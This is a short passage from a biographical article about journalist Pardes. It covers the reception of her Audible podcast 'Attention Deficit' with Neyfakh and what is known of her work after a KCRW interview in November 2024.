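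*Attention Deficit* seems to have attracted fewer reviews than the first series. Crime Writers On devoted an episode to it, and CHADD, an organization for people with ADHD, shared the WNYC interview with its readers. Most of the published opinions are favorable comments from Audible customers. One, a retired child psychiatrist, recommended it to the whole profession. Another praised it for leaving listeners to draw their own conclusions, which is also how Pardes talked about it.

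### After 2024

The latest dated record of Pardes's work is an interview about *Attention Deficit* that she and Neyfakh gave to KCRW on November 26, 2024. Neyfakh has since made *OnlyFantasy*, an Audible series about the subscription site OnlyFans, with a different co-host, Gracie Canaan. Searches found no work by Pardes from 2025 or 2026, but that doesn't mean she stopped working, since she also published almost nothing in the year before *The Vaping Wars* came out, while she was reporting it.
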